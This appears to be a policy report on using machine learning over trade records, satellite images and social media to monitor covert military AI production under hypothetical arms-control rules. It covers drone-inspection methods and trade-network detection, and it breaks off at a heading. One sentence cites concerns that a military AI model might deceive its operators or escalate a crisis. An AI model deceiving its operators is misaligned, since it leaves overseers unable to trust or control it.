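# Using machine learning on open and commercial data to detect secret military AI production

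## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Governments that agree to limit military artificial intelligence (AI) will want to know whether the others are complying. One proposal is to run machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, on records that anyone can read or buy, such as shipping records, purchase notices, social media posts and satellite images. The hope is that secret production leaves traces in these records, and that software can find them among millions of entries, more than any human staff could read.

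Suppose a state has signed a limit on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. A year later it wants several thousand small AI computers, each about the size of a playing card, that let a drone recognise objects without a radio link to its operator. Half a dozen trading companies order them instead of the defence ministry, each in quantities that would suit a robotics start-up. Meanwhile a new plant opens in a provincial town, and some of its workers post photographs online of a lunch break, a row of workbenches and a colleague's birthday in front of a stack of crates.

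An analyst who saw only one of these things would learn almost nothing, so analysts would want a monitoring system to connect them. The trading companies all date from the same few months, and two share a director. None had bought this kind of board before, and together they have bought far more than the local makers of farm drones could use. The deliveries end near a building that is missing from last year's satellite images, and the crates in the birthday photograph carry the name of a drone motor manufacturer. There may still be an innocent explanation, because the same boards and motors go into crop sprayers and delivery drones. Almost everything in this example is *dual-use*, a term for goods and skills that have both civilian and military uses.

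### Monitoring, verification and public information

The vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control. *Verification*, a mid-1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the work into gathering data, processing them into usable form, analysing them, and the hard step of deciding whether the observed event is a violation. At that last stage, according to the book, analysts commonly bring in information from other sources, since a single observation rarely settles the matter.

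*Monitoring* means collecting and analysing information about what a state is doing. *Verification* means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a state is keeping an agreement. Machine learning is a tool for monitoring. If software flags one of the trading companies, that is a reason to look harder at it, but governments or a treaty body must decide whether the state has broken the agreement.

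States have mostly monitored agreements by *national technical means*, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools they can use without the other side's help. *Publicly available information* is anything the public can lawfully read, obtain or buy, including commercial databases and satellite images. The two overlap more than they used to, because customers can now buy the kind of images that once only government satellites could take. Using public sources for monitoring is not new. SIPRI gives reading another state's scientific journals as an example of monitoring, alongside photographing its military installations from space. Machine learning makes it possible to read far more of these sources.

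Public data would also lack, by default, the legal protection that treaties have given to national technical means. When SIPRI's book appeared, most recent treaties forbade the parties to interfere with one another's national technical means or to defeat them by deliberate concealment. Camouflage and deception remained legitimate against other kinds of intelligence gathering. Unless a future agreement protected public data, the state in the example could close its company register and order the plant's workers off social media without breaking any promise.

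### How the software sorts records

A *classifier* is a program that puts each item into a category, such as "ordinary buyer" or "possible front company". Programmers once wrote the rules for this by hand. In machine learning, the program derives the rules from *training data*, a collection of past examples. In *AI for Arms Control*, a short paper from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, Schörnig explains the usual method using photographs of cats and dogs. People label a set of photographs, the software looks for statistical similarities within each group, and the resulting model can then label new photographs. For the trading companies, the training data would be purchase records for which investigators already know which buyers were fronts.

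Most classifiers do not give a plain yes or no. They give a *score*. Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, uses the example of an image that a program rates as 9 per cent likely to show a car, 72 per cent a person and 19 per cent an animal. What happens next is up to the people who built the system. They choose a *threshold*, the score above which an item goes to an analyst. Two measures describe the result:

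- The *detection rate* is the share of real violations that a system flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that a system flags.

With the same model and records, analysts can catch more fronts only by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 trading companies, 20 buy for the secret plant. At a threshold of 0.8, the software flags 12 of the 20 and 10 of the 980 innocent companies, so the detection rate is 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate about 1 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the detection rate to 90 per cent, or 18 of the 20, but also raises the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, or 98 innocent companies. A score of 0.8 means that a company closely resembles the fronts in the training data. It amounts to an 80 per cent chance of guilt only if the training data contain fronts and honest buyers in the same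 proportions as the real world, which they seldom do.

When there are no examples of violations to learn from, an alternative is *anomaly detection*, which means training a model on normal records and flagging those that do not fit. This suits new kinds of violation, but it also flags harmless records that are unusual, such as those of a firm that has just won its first big civilian contract.

Faults in the data affect both methods. Schörnig warns that the choice of training data greatly affects how well an algorithm performs. Lueck describes how a model can follow its examples so exactly that it fails on anything new. He also describes a feedback loop in predictive policing, in which officers patrol where the software sends them, record more offences there because they are present, and so confirm the prediction. Treaty monitors could fall into the same loop by searching hardest in the state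 they already distrust. The most accurate models also tend to be the hardest to explain, which makes it harder to persuade another government that a suspicion has grounds. Schörnig concludes that for the foreseeable future AI should only support human inspectors.

### Three meanings of "military AI production"

*Covert production* means making or training a prohibited or undeclared military AI system while concealing it from other parties. "Making or training" covers at least three activities, and the traces they leave have little in common.

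One is building weapons that carry AI, as in the example. This is manufacturing, so it needs boards, cameras, motors, batteries and explosives, a building to assemble them in, and workers on site. Arms controllers know this sort of problem from missiles and tanks, although the parts here are smaller and far more common.

Another is training large models in data centres, which takes thousands of specialised chips, a heavy supply of electricity and cooling equipment. These are big, expensive and hard to move, but an observer cannot tell from them what a model is for, since a building that trains a model for planning air strikes can look just like one that trains a model for customer service.

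The last is writing or adapting software, which a small team can do without shipping any goods across a border. The team can download a free model, train it further on images of military vehicles using ordinary or rented computers, and load the result onto drones sold as remote-controlled.

Lueck argues that AI escapes traditional arms control because it lacks the physical qualities and transparent operation that existing methods of limitation depend on. This is true of software, but less so of drone factories and data centres, which are physical. The proposal therefore looks most promising for weapons and large-scale training. For software, it has to rely on indirect traces such as job adverts, publications and the movements of skilled people. An observable trace that an activity tends to leave is its *signature*, and the proposal depends heavily on how strong each activity's signature is.

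### Where the idea comes from

Researchers have considered using computers for arms control since at least the 1980s. *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, which SIPRI published in that decade, had a part on "Applications in arms control analysis". In it, Torleiv Orhaug wrote about computers in monitoring and verification technologies, and Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour gave a game-theoretic analysis of verification. The editor, Allan Din, presented ARMCO-1, an expert system for nuclear arms control. An expert system works from rules that people have written. According to Schörnig, processing power and memory severely limited the AI of that time.

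By 2022 he could point to several projects that used machine learning instead. Analysts had trained software to identify working nuclear facilities in photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, to tell copper mills from uranium mills, and to spot smuggled small arms in X-ray images of shipping containers. All were still at the proof-of-concept stage. *Signals in the Noise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partner C4ADS, applied the same approach to trade records to look for illicit nuclear commerce.

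The other idea behind the proposal is *societal verification*, in which citizens and public data help check whether a state is complying. The physicist Joseph Rotblat argued for it in the early 1990s, when he was writing about how the world might safely give up nuclear weapons. He wanted national laws that would make it every citizen's right and duty to report a suspected violation to an international authority. About twenty years later Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms control official in the US State Department, asked what smartphones and social media might contribute. Rotblat's citizens knowingly take a risk by reporting, whereas the workers in the example are only posting pictures of a birthday, from which other people draw the inference. This requires less courage from the public, but it gives monitors weaker evidence, since nobody who understands the plant has confirmed anything.

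No single origin can be shown for the idea of using AI to police limits on AI itself. The SIPRI volume covered AI and disarmament in one chapter and AI in arms control analysis in a separate part. Lueck connects the two subjects more closely. He thinks general military transparency matters more because AI in weapons is hard to limit by type or number, and that machine learning can help with transparency. He calls the technology part of both the problem and the solution. However, most of the gains he expects are in reading satellite images, video and sensor data for arms control in general, and he does not claim that software can detect a breach of an AI limit.

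### What there is to monitor today

As of late November 2026, no treaty sets a binding limit specifically on military AI. The general laws of war apply to weapons that use AI, and some governments say these laws are enough.

The main attempt to go further has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. According to the Associated Press account in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening treaty negotiations, but their proposal failed. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according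 to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

A News reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed to 163 states that had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. But the convention works by consensus, so one objector can block an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding approach. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account based on the Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as leading the opposition and lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

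The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, ahead of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, described plans for the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents.

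Bessent went further after the meeting, telling the broadcaster CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks. Such an understanding may be useful, but it is not a treaty, and this is one official's spoken account of it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

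Even if it were one, a system that watches factories could do little to check compliance. Bessent described a rule about how states *use* AI, so a state could build hundreds of thousands of drones and still comply, provided a person approved each major operation. Traces of production would count as evidence of cheating only if states agreed to limit what they make or train, or at least to declare it. Neither the Geneva mandate nor the Shenzhen understanding contains such a limit or duty.

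Export controls are the closest thing to a rule about production, and one state imposes them on others without their agreement. Bessent said in the same interview that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department had just moved to tighten access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Enforcing such controls takes much the same detective work as in the trading companies example. Schörnig counts export control among the promising uses of AI, but notes that it is not, strictly speaking, verification.

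For arms control proper, then, the proposal prepares for agreements that do not exist. Its supporters can reply that the tools should come before the agreements. SIPRI observed that the reason states most often gave for not signing treaties in the 1980s was that the treaties could not be adequately verified, and that the states giving this reason were almost always Western. Schörnig expects better tools to weaken the case of those who say reliable verification is impossible. But SIPRI also noted that some states' demands for verifiability had stayed well ahead of technical progress, so better methods did not bring signatures. ABC News reported a different objection in Geneva, describing Russia, the United States and other leading developers as wanting a freer hand, which better monitoring would not address.

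### The five premises

The argument for monitoring military AI through public data rests on five premises. None has to hold perfectly, because Schörnig gives verification two fairly modest aims, to make cheating more expensive and to warn of it in time to respond. He accepts that even dense measures cannot guarantee that every violation is detected. But the premises depend on one another. A clear signature is of little use if a violator can erase it by setting up a few more shell companies, and even a correct alert achieves little unless some government will act on it.

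1. Covert production leaves traces in publicly available information. For the secret plant these would be the purchases, the building and the photographs. For a team adapting software there might be very few.
2. Software can pick out those traces without raising too many false alarms. It has to separate the plant's suppliers from a much larger number of honest firms that buy the same parts, and with few known cases to learn from.
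3. A violator cannot cheaply hide the traces or plant false ones. The state in the example knows that others are watching, and it can change how it buys, builds and hires.
4. Someone can act on the findings. An alert has to lead to something, such as a question to the state concerned, an inspection or a public accusation, and the evidence has to be good enough to support that step.
5. The monitoring costs less than it is worth. The costs include analysts' time and data licences, the harm to firms and people that come under suspicion wrongly, and whatever the monitoring gives away about the state that does it or the people it watches.

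## What a violation would look like from outside

The treaty's terms determine whether the traces of the secret plant in the earlier example point to a violation. If the treaty forbids only drones that choose their own targets, a plant that makes remotely piloted drones is lawful, but it leaves much the same evidence in purchases, buildings and photographs. A trace therefore helps a monitor detect violations only if lawful activity seldom leaves it too.

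*Distinguishability* is how easily an outside observer can tell a prohibited activity from a permitted one. It varies widely between technologies, and for a single technology it can change within a few years.

### Why some weapons are easier to limit than others

The fullest account of the idea comes from Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), who compared the record of arms control across twenty-four military technologies. They apply distinguishability to the line between military and civilian uses, and judge it by four attributes:

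- *Physical characteristics.* A warship differs from a cargo ship in size, shape and material, while some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
- *Development pathway.* Some technologies need the same equipment and manufacturing methods for either use, and others need separate ones.
- *Deployment pattern.* Armed forces may keep or use the military version in visibly different places.
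- *Conversion speed.* If turning a civilian item into a weapon takes a long time, observers have longer to notice.

The history of long-range rockets shows how much it matters whether a monitor can tell military technology from civilian. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits. Some historians credit better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that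 missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. If they are right, better software for finding sites will do little for a monitor who cannot tell what the sites are for.

Inspection is the usual remedy when outside observation falls short. How readily states accept it depends on what Vaynman and Volpe call *integration*, how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear plants are hard to classify from outside but are separate from most other activity, so inspectors who enter one learn little about the rest of a country's forces. By contrast, inspectors checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones could learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how a commercial rival makes its power systems.

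Two researchers use the term "dead zone" for technologies that combine low distinguishability with high integration, where states need intrusive inspections but will not accept them. They put drones in this category from 2006 onwards, and find that states have since considered limits on them but agreed to none. They expect military AI to end up there too, because any signs of its purpose would be hidden in source code that states will not disclose.

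That last judgement is a forecast. The study's data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leave out components and technologies that only improve a weapon, which is largely what AI does. The study's authors also assigned the grades themselves. Even so, their comparison may make the prospects for some AI rules look better than they are, because it concerns telling weapons from civilian goods, while a treaty on autonomy would require monitors to tell one weapon from another.

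### Three imagined rules

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. Narrower rules differ in how much of a breach an outsider could see, and three hypothetical rules cover most of that range. An *autonomy ban* forbids drones that choose targets without a human. A *drone cap* limits how many such drones a state may hold. A *declaration duty* requires states to announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model.

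| Rule | What a violator must build or buy | Traces it may leave | Lawful activity that leaves the same traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy ban | Targeting software, images to train it, and drones with cameras and processors, which the state may already own | Job adverts for vision engineers, orders for small AI computers, test flights | Making remotely piloted drones that help the operator spot objects; making crop sprayers and delivery drones |
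| Drone cap | Airframes, motors, batteries, processors and explosives in bulk; assembly halls and stores | Large parts orders, new buildings, lorry traffic, hiring | Civilian drone production; making remotely piloted military drones; replacing losses; filling export orders |
| Declaration duty | Thousands of specialised chips, a large power supply, cooling and fast networks | Chip purchases, construction, new power lines, cooling equipment | Running finished models for customers; scientific computing; many training runs below the threshold |

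### Undeclared training runs

Because all large runs must be declared, monitors do not have to work out what a model is for, which is the hardest question. An undeclared run would break the rule whether a bank or an air force carried it out, so monitors only need to determine whether someone is carrying out a large run that is not on the list.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a rule of this kind between the United States and China. He argues that a large training run needs so much equipment and coordination that it can produce evidence before the model is finished. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues add that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects.

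The number of chips limits how soon a site can reach the declaration threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A site with 10,000 chips then needs about 290 days of uninterrupted work, and a site with 100,000 chips needs about 29. An observer who can estimate the number of chips from outside can work out the most computation the site could have done since it opened, but not what the site actually did. The larger site could spend a month on one very large run, on hundreds of small experiments or on answering customers' questions, and only the large run would need a declaration.

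Daley writes that a monitor might want records of how hard the chips worked, how they were connected, what passed over the network and what the training job involved to settle the matter. Nobody publishes such records. A violator could also split a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency. If so, monitors would have to watch small data centres as well as large ones.

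Searching from outside is still useful because inspectors who visited only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on nuclear sites that states had declared. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although the weapons programmes concerned all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. Satellite images and purchase records could point inspectors to a large data centre that a state had not declared.

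More searching would not fix the rule's other weaknesses. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, and some models gain ability after training by doing more computation for each answer. Daley therefore treats the size of a run as a warning sign rather than a measure of what a model can do. Monitors also have to find a run before the developer copies the finished model, because finding it later gives them information but no warning. The declaration duty would also miss a team that adapts a free model for drones, because that takes a tiny fraction of the threshold computation.

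### Counting drones

Checking whether a state has kept to a cap requires a count, and public data give only a rough one. Suppose trade records show 80,000 motors of a suitable size entering a state in one year, enough for 20,000 four-motor drones. Analysts estimate that civilian firms there built between 12,000 and 18,000 drones. That leaves enough motors for 2,000 to 8,000 more, before any allowance for spares, home-made motors or stocks from earlier years. If the cap allows the state 5,000 more drones, the analysts cannot tell whether it has complied. If the state were secretly building 100,000, it would need 400,000 extra motors, a gap that would be hard to explain away.

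The cap applies to what a state holds, so monitors would also have to subtract losses and exports from production. A state at war may make a great many drones and lose most of them within months, while another may export them. Both have reasons to be vague about how many they lose or sell.

Past treaties suggest that large weapons can be counted from a distance. Vaynman and Volpe describe how the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleship tonnage without inspections, because heavy guns and armour made the ships easy to recognise and shipyards built them differently from merchant vessels. For combat aircraft and armoured vehicles, which are smaller and easier to hide, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe provided for on-site inspections but limited when and where inspectors could go. Small drones fit in crates, so a cap on them would need at least as much access for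 inspectors.

Even with a perfect count of drones, the monitor would have to know how many of the drones in a warehouse choose their own targets, because the imagined cap covers only those. The autonomy ban has the same problem. A cap on all armed drones of a given size would avoid it.

### The same drone with different software

Two armed drones from the same production line could have the same airframe, camera and small AI computer, and each could carry an explosive charge. Their software picks out vehicles in the video and recognises tanks equally well. On one drone, the software draws a box around a tank and waits for the operator to approve the attack, while the other drone attacks without waiting for approval. The difference may be a few lines of code, or a setting that removes the wait.

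A monitor can therefore learn very little about compliance with an autonomy ban from orders for AI computers. Even a processor recovered from a crashed drone would show only that the drone could have recognised objects, not who chose the target.

A state could also build and store its drones in lawful form, show them to visitors, and load the autonomous software at a depot only when war seems close. Conversion speed, one of the four attributes that Vaynman and Volpe list, would then be about as unfavourable as it can be. Copying the software onto thousands of drones requires no shipments, construction or new parts. If the ban also covered development, monitors could look for the engineers, the training images and the trials. But a state needs much the same engineers and images to help human pilots find targets.

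Arms control has dealt with lookalike weapons before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because their warheads differed. The two drones, while in storage, have no comparable physical difference that an instrument outside the casing could measure.

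Their behaviour in combat may differ, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states might do better to regulate conduct than possession. But they acknowledge that a breach would then become visible only after the damage is done. Public footage of an attack would also be ambiguous. A drone that keeps going while its radio link is jammed may be choosing its own target, but it may also be controlled through a fibre-optic cable or following a vehicle that its operator selected earlier.

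### Inspecting the machine itself

If the outside of a drone reveals so little, inspectors have to look inside. In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) describes how they might establish whether a machine contains AI and what that AI can control.

His main proposal treats a drone as a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, sensors and weapon release, which the owner and the inspectors agree to divide into two groups. *Verification zones* are open to inspection, while *quarantine zones* stay secret and inspectors assume that anything inside them may be AI. To check that a human decides on each attack, an inspector examines the weapon-release subsystem and traces where its instructions come from. The drone fails if they can come from a quarantine zone, since AI might be sending them. It passes if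 they come only from a verification zone that leads back to a human operator.

Designers could make this easier by not wiring the weapon to the secret subsystems, or by routing all instructions through a *checkpoint*, a short, readable program that passes on only authorised ones. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not an order to fire. Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons are not built this way and that the necessary changes could be substantial.

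A quicker check is to open the casing and look for AI chips. He expected large, expensive autonomous weapons to need them because ordinary processors would be too slow, but he thought an ordinary processor might be enough for a small drone. If so, a small drone without an AI chip could still be autonomous. Finding a chip is also weak evidence of a violation of the autonomy ban, since a lawful drone may carry one to assist its pilot.

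Mittelsteadt is candid that the owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors had left. He proposes several ways of noticing:

- *Hashing.* A mathematical function turns the drone's code into a short string of characters. Changing even a little of the code produces a very different string, and nobody can readily work back from the string to the code. Inspectors keep the string and compare it with a fresh one on their next visit.
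- *Scrambled code.* Inspectors keep a copy of the program that still runs but that nobody can easily read, and compare copies later. When he wrote, experts could undo the best scrambling in about a day.
- *Emission monitoring.* A sensor on the drone learns the pattern of electromagnetic radiation that its electronics give off while running the approved code, and reports departures from it. In one project a similar method caught malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time, but wear, nearby power lines and software that alters itself might all disturb the readings.

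Each of these methods requires the owner to hand over the machine, and usually to let inspectors return or leave a device attached. Each also covers only the machines inspectors see, so a state could show them approved drones in one warehouse and keep others in a second. None of the methods uses public data. Satellite images or purchase records might suggest which warehouse to ask about, but engineers would then need access to the code to determine whether the machines are autonomous.

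### Which rules open data could help monitor

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period, because there are severe political obstacles as well as technical ones. The progress they foresee on data centres depends on cooperation between states, which would fit purpose-built monitoring hardware inside the buildings and set up a jointly checked centre to process the results without exposing secrets. Without cooperation, they think, states can learn the broad outline of each other's activities, such as investment in computing and power, but little about the computations themselves. An outside observer using only public data is unlikely to learn more.

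Fujimoto and Benz are more pessimistic, and argue that neither the diplomacy nor the technical methods of arms control are ready for military AI. They compare it with biological weapons, where dual-use research, private industry and the spread of laboratory skills have kept states from agreeing on formal verification. But much of their argument is about whether a model might deceive its operators or escalate a crisis, which no current method can rule out. Monitors of the three imagined rules would have a narrower task, because they would need to know what a state has built or trained without having to predict how those systems will behave.

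The two authors see promise in limiting computation for military AI alone, which might spare civilian developers, but they first want research on whether computation tracks risk in military systems. A monitor outside the building would also have to know which runs were military. The declaration duty avoids this problem by covering everyone, but it burdens civilian firms that have nothing to do with weapons.

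Open data is therefore most useful for checking the declaration duty, where it could reveal a large undeclared data centre, though not what the centre computes. It could help with a drone cap if the breach were large and the cap applied to all armed drones of a certain size. It is of little use for the autonomy ban beyond hints about who is working on the technology. The premise that covert production leaves traces holds fairly well for buildings and bulk hardware, but poorly for the software that distinguishes a banned drone from a lawful one.

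Negotiators could respond by writing rules about what outsiders can see. Those rules would also limit many remotely piloted drones, which armed forces already use and may not want to give up.

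## Parts orders: finding buyers in trade and purchase records

If the state in the opening example imports its small AI computers, every shipment creates paperwork, and some of it ends up for sale. The basic document is the *bill of lading*, which describes what is being shipped, how much and where to, according to *Bill of lading*, a glossary entry from the Canadian bank BDC. The shipper and the carrier both sign it, and it travels with the cargo.

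Customs offices record these details, some governments release them, and data companies sell them in searchable form. FAS's *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data*, a survey of such databases, describes PIERS, whose American records go back to 2003. Subscribers can search it by the names and addresses of sender and recipient, the ship, the ports, and the weight and description of the goods. Researchers call this *bill-of-lading-level* data, even when the goods went by air or road. Coverage is patchy. Another database in the survey covered 17 countries, 13 of them in Latin America, but not China. Analysts studying a country that publishes no trade records have to look for its shipments in its trading partners' records.

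Customs records also carry a product code, which most countries take from the Harmonized System. Code 930190, for example, covers military weapons such as automatic firearms. In their 2021 study, NTI and C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched for sensitive goods by pulling out every shipment under the relevant codes. They found this of little use for identifying new suspects because the codes are too broad. Whether a valve needs an export licence can depend on its size and material, but the code may record only that it is a valve. A code for computer parts can likewise cover both a gaming card and a chip for training large models.

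Jason Arterburn, a programme director at C4ADS, points out in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) that no bill of lading specifically identifies a nuclear weapon component. Because written descriptions of cargo add little, the analysts paid less attention to what was shipped and more to who was trading with whom.

### From known buyers to unknown ones

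C4ADS first tried this approach at scale on Pakistan, which makes nuclear weapons and buys some of the equipment abroad in spite of international restrictions. Margolin (2020), in *Trick of the Trade*, written with Irina Bukharin, describes a search in three steps:

1. *Start from known buyers.* Analysts took 55 Pakistani companies and organisations that the American or Japanese government had named as buyers for the country's nuclear programme.
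2. *Move out to their foreign suppliers.* In more than 4 million customs records, the analysts found 955 foreign companies that had shipped goods to at least one of the 55. Only 33 had supplied two or more, and the analysts called these the *central suppliers*.
3. *Move back in to other buyers.* The analysts looked at the central suppliers' other Pakistani customers, including what they bought, where they were and who owned them. They judged 46 companies that were on no government list to be at high risk of buying for the nuclear programme.

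In the opening example, the method would work only if one of the half-dozen trading companies were already on a list. Analysts could then find the distributor that sold it the boards and look for the other trading companies among that distributor's customers.

In the Pakistani search, the analysts suspected 46 buyers. NTI's summary, however, lists 55 known entities, 36,000 shipments and 3,080 "new entities of concern in Pakistan". In Margolin's original account, the 3,080 are all the Pakistani and foreign companies in the wider network, which the analysts drew by adding every Pakistani customer of the 955 suppliers. These companies were connected by 35,872 shipments. The difference matters in practice because a small team can look into 46 companies one by one, but not 3,080.

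Sharing a supplier is weak evidence, so the analysts looked for other signs. One of the central suppliers was Sunton Tech, a Hong Kong seller of electronic components. In 2016 and 2017 it sent at least 60 shipments to an alias of a Pakistani organisation that the United States had listed in 2014 for illicitly buying missile and drone technology. It also sent at least ten shipments to an unlisted firm that shared an address with a reported buying agent for one of Pakistan's nuclear weapons laboratories. No government had listed Sunton Tech itself. None of this establishes that a particular shipment was illegal. Margolin says analysts can seldom determine that because export licences are not public.

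The method also misses goods that smugglers carry past customs. A more serious limit for arms control is that the search looked for unknown buyers within a known programme. A new AI treaty would need to guard against unknown programmes, which Margolin expects to be much harder to find.

India has no comparable public list of nuclear buyers, so C4ADS started from the government's own purchase notices. From more than 40,000 notices, it identified 222 companies that had worked for one or more of seven nuclear sites outside international inspection. Of these, 86 had worked for at least two. Such work was not necessarily illicit. With this method, analysts can build a starting list without waiting for a government to name offenders, provided the state publishes its purchase notices.

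### Catching misspelt names

This work was laborious, so NTI and C4ADS tested whether machine learning could do parts of it. They began with company names, which clerks write in many different ways. In the study's made-up example, a search for "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." would miss a record that lists the company as "Big Tech Electric".

The best-performing model was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each sort records through a series of tests, such as whether the address is in a certain district or the goods include electronics. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their results. Because the model used the address, goods and trading partners as well as the name, it could identify a company even when its name had an unfamiliar spelling.

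The engineers trained the model by *positive-unlabelled learning*, which suits data in which only some of the positives are known. The known positives were shipments they could already tie to listed companies. They could not treat the rest as negatives, because the rest included shipments by the same companies under misspelt names.

In a common version of the technique, the model first learns to predict whether a record has a label. Suppose that only a quarter of the listed companies' shipments have one, and that chance alone decides which. The probability that a listed company received a shipment is then:

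*P*(listed company) = *P*(label) ÷ 0.25

After correction, a shipment with a 20 per cent chance of having a label has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to a listed company. If a company varies its name on purpose, its shipments are no longer labelled at random, and the corrected probabilities may be badly wrong.

The random forest found 12,000 additional shipments, roughly doubled the number flagged for known companies and saved analysts 200 hours. In one weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46. After about an hour's review, analysts judged two of these to be false alarms and found several shipments by known companies that the manual screening had missed. They also noticed that one ship had carried several of the flagged shipments, so they examined the rest of its cargo and circulated a report within two days of the goods' arrival.

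Two false alarms in 46 is a good result, but the task was fairly easy because the model was searching for companies already on a list. NTI acknowledges that the model did poorly at finding new ones. The figures also don't give a detection rate, which would require checking the 6,133 shipments that the model did not flag.

### Flagging unusual shipments

To find new suspects, the engineers used an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each record into a shorter code and then rebuilds the record from that code. The code is too short to hold everything, so the network relies on patterns that recur in its training data. It rebuilds familiar records well and unfamiliar ones badly, so records with large rebuilding errors can be flagged as anomalies.

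The usual measure of how badly is the *reconstruction error*. If numbers *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> describe a shipment, and the network returns *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>, then:

error = (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + … + (*x*<sub>n</sub> − *y*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose three numbers between 0 and 1 stand for a shipment's weight, the variety of goods in it and how often the buyer has used that supplier. The network receives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and returns 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The error is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.25 + 0, or 0.26, and nearly all of it comes from the variety of goods. If most shipments have errors near 0.01, this one goes to an analyst.

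NTI and C4ADS trained their autoencoder on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to the country's weapons programme. They then ran it on all 4.3 million rows of data and looked for other shipments with reconstruction errors as large as those of the excluded companies, which produced 50 leads. During the project, the US government listed at least four companies that had come to the analysts' attention through the autoencoder.

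One lead suggests that the autoencoder can find companies the three-step search misses. The company was about half an hour from a nuclear research laboratory and enrichment plant, and had no trace online or in company registers. It had received lathes, chemical scrubbers, heat exchangers, valves and measuring instruments. The three-step search had missed it because it had no recorded trade with any company previously linked to a weapons programme. The United States later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

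The autoencoder's training data still included shipments from unknown offenders, treated as "normal" trade. A few among millions would hardly matter, but if a state had many secret buyers with similar habits, the network could learn to reconstruct their records well and so fail to flag them. The engineers also left the known offenders out of the training data, which may partly explain why those companies had large reconstruction errors, since a network tends to do worse on any company that wasn't in its training data. A fair test would leave out some innocent companies as well and compare the errors.

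### What a US listing proves

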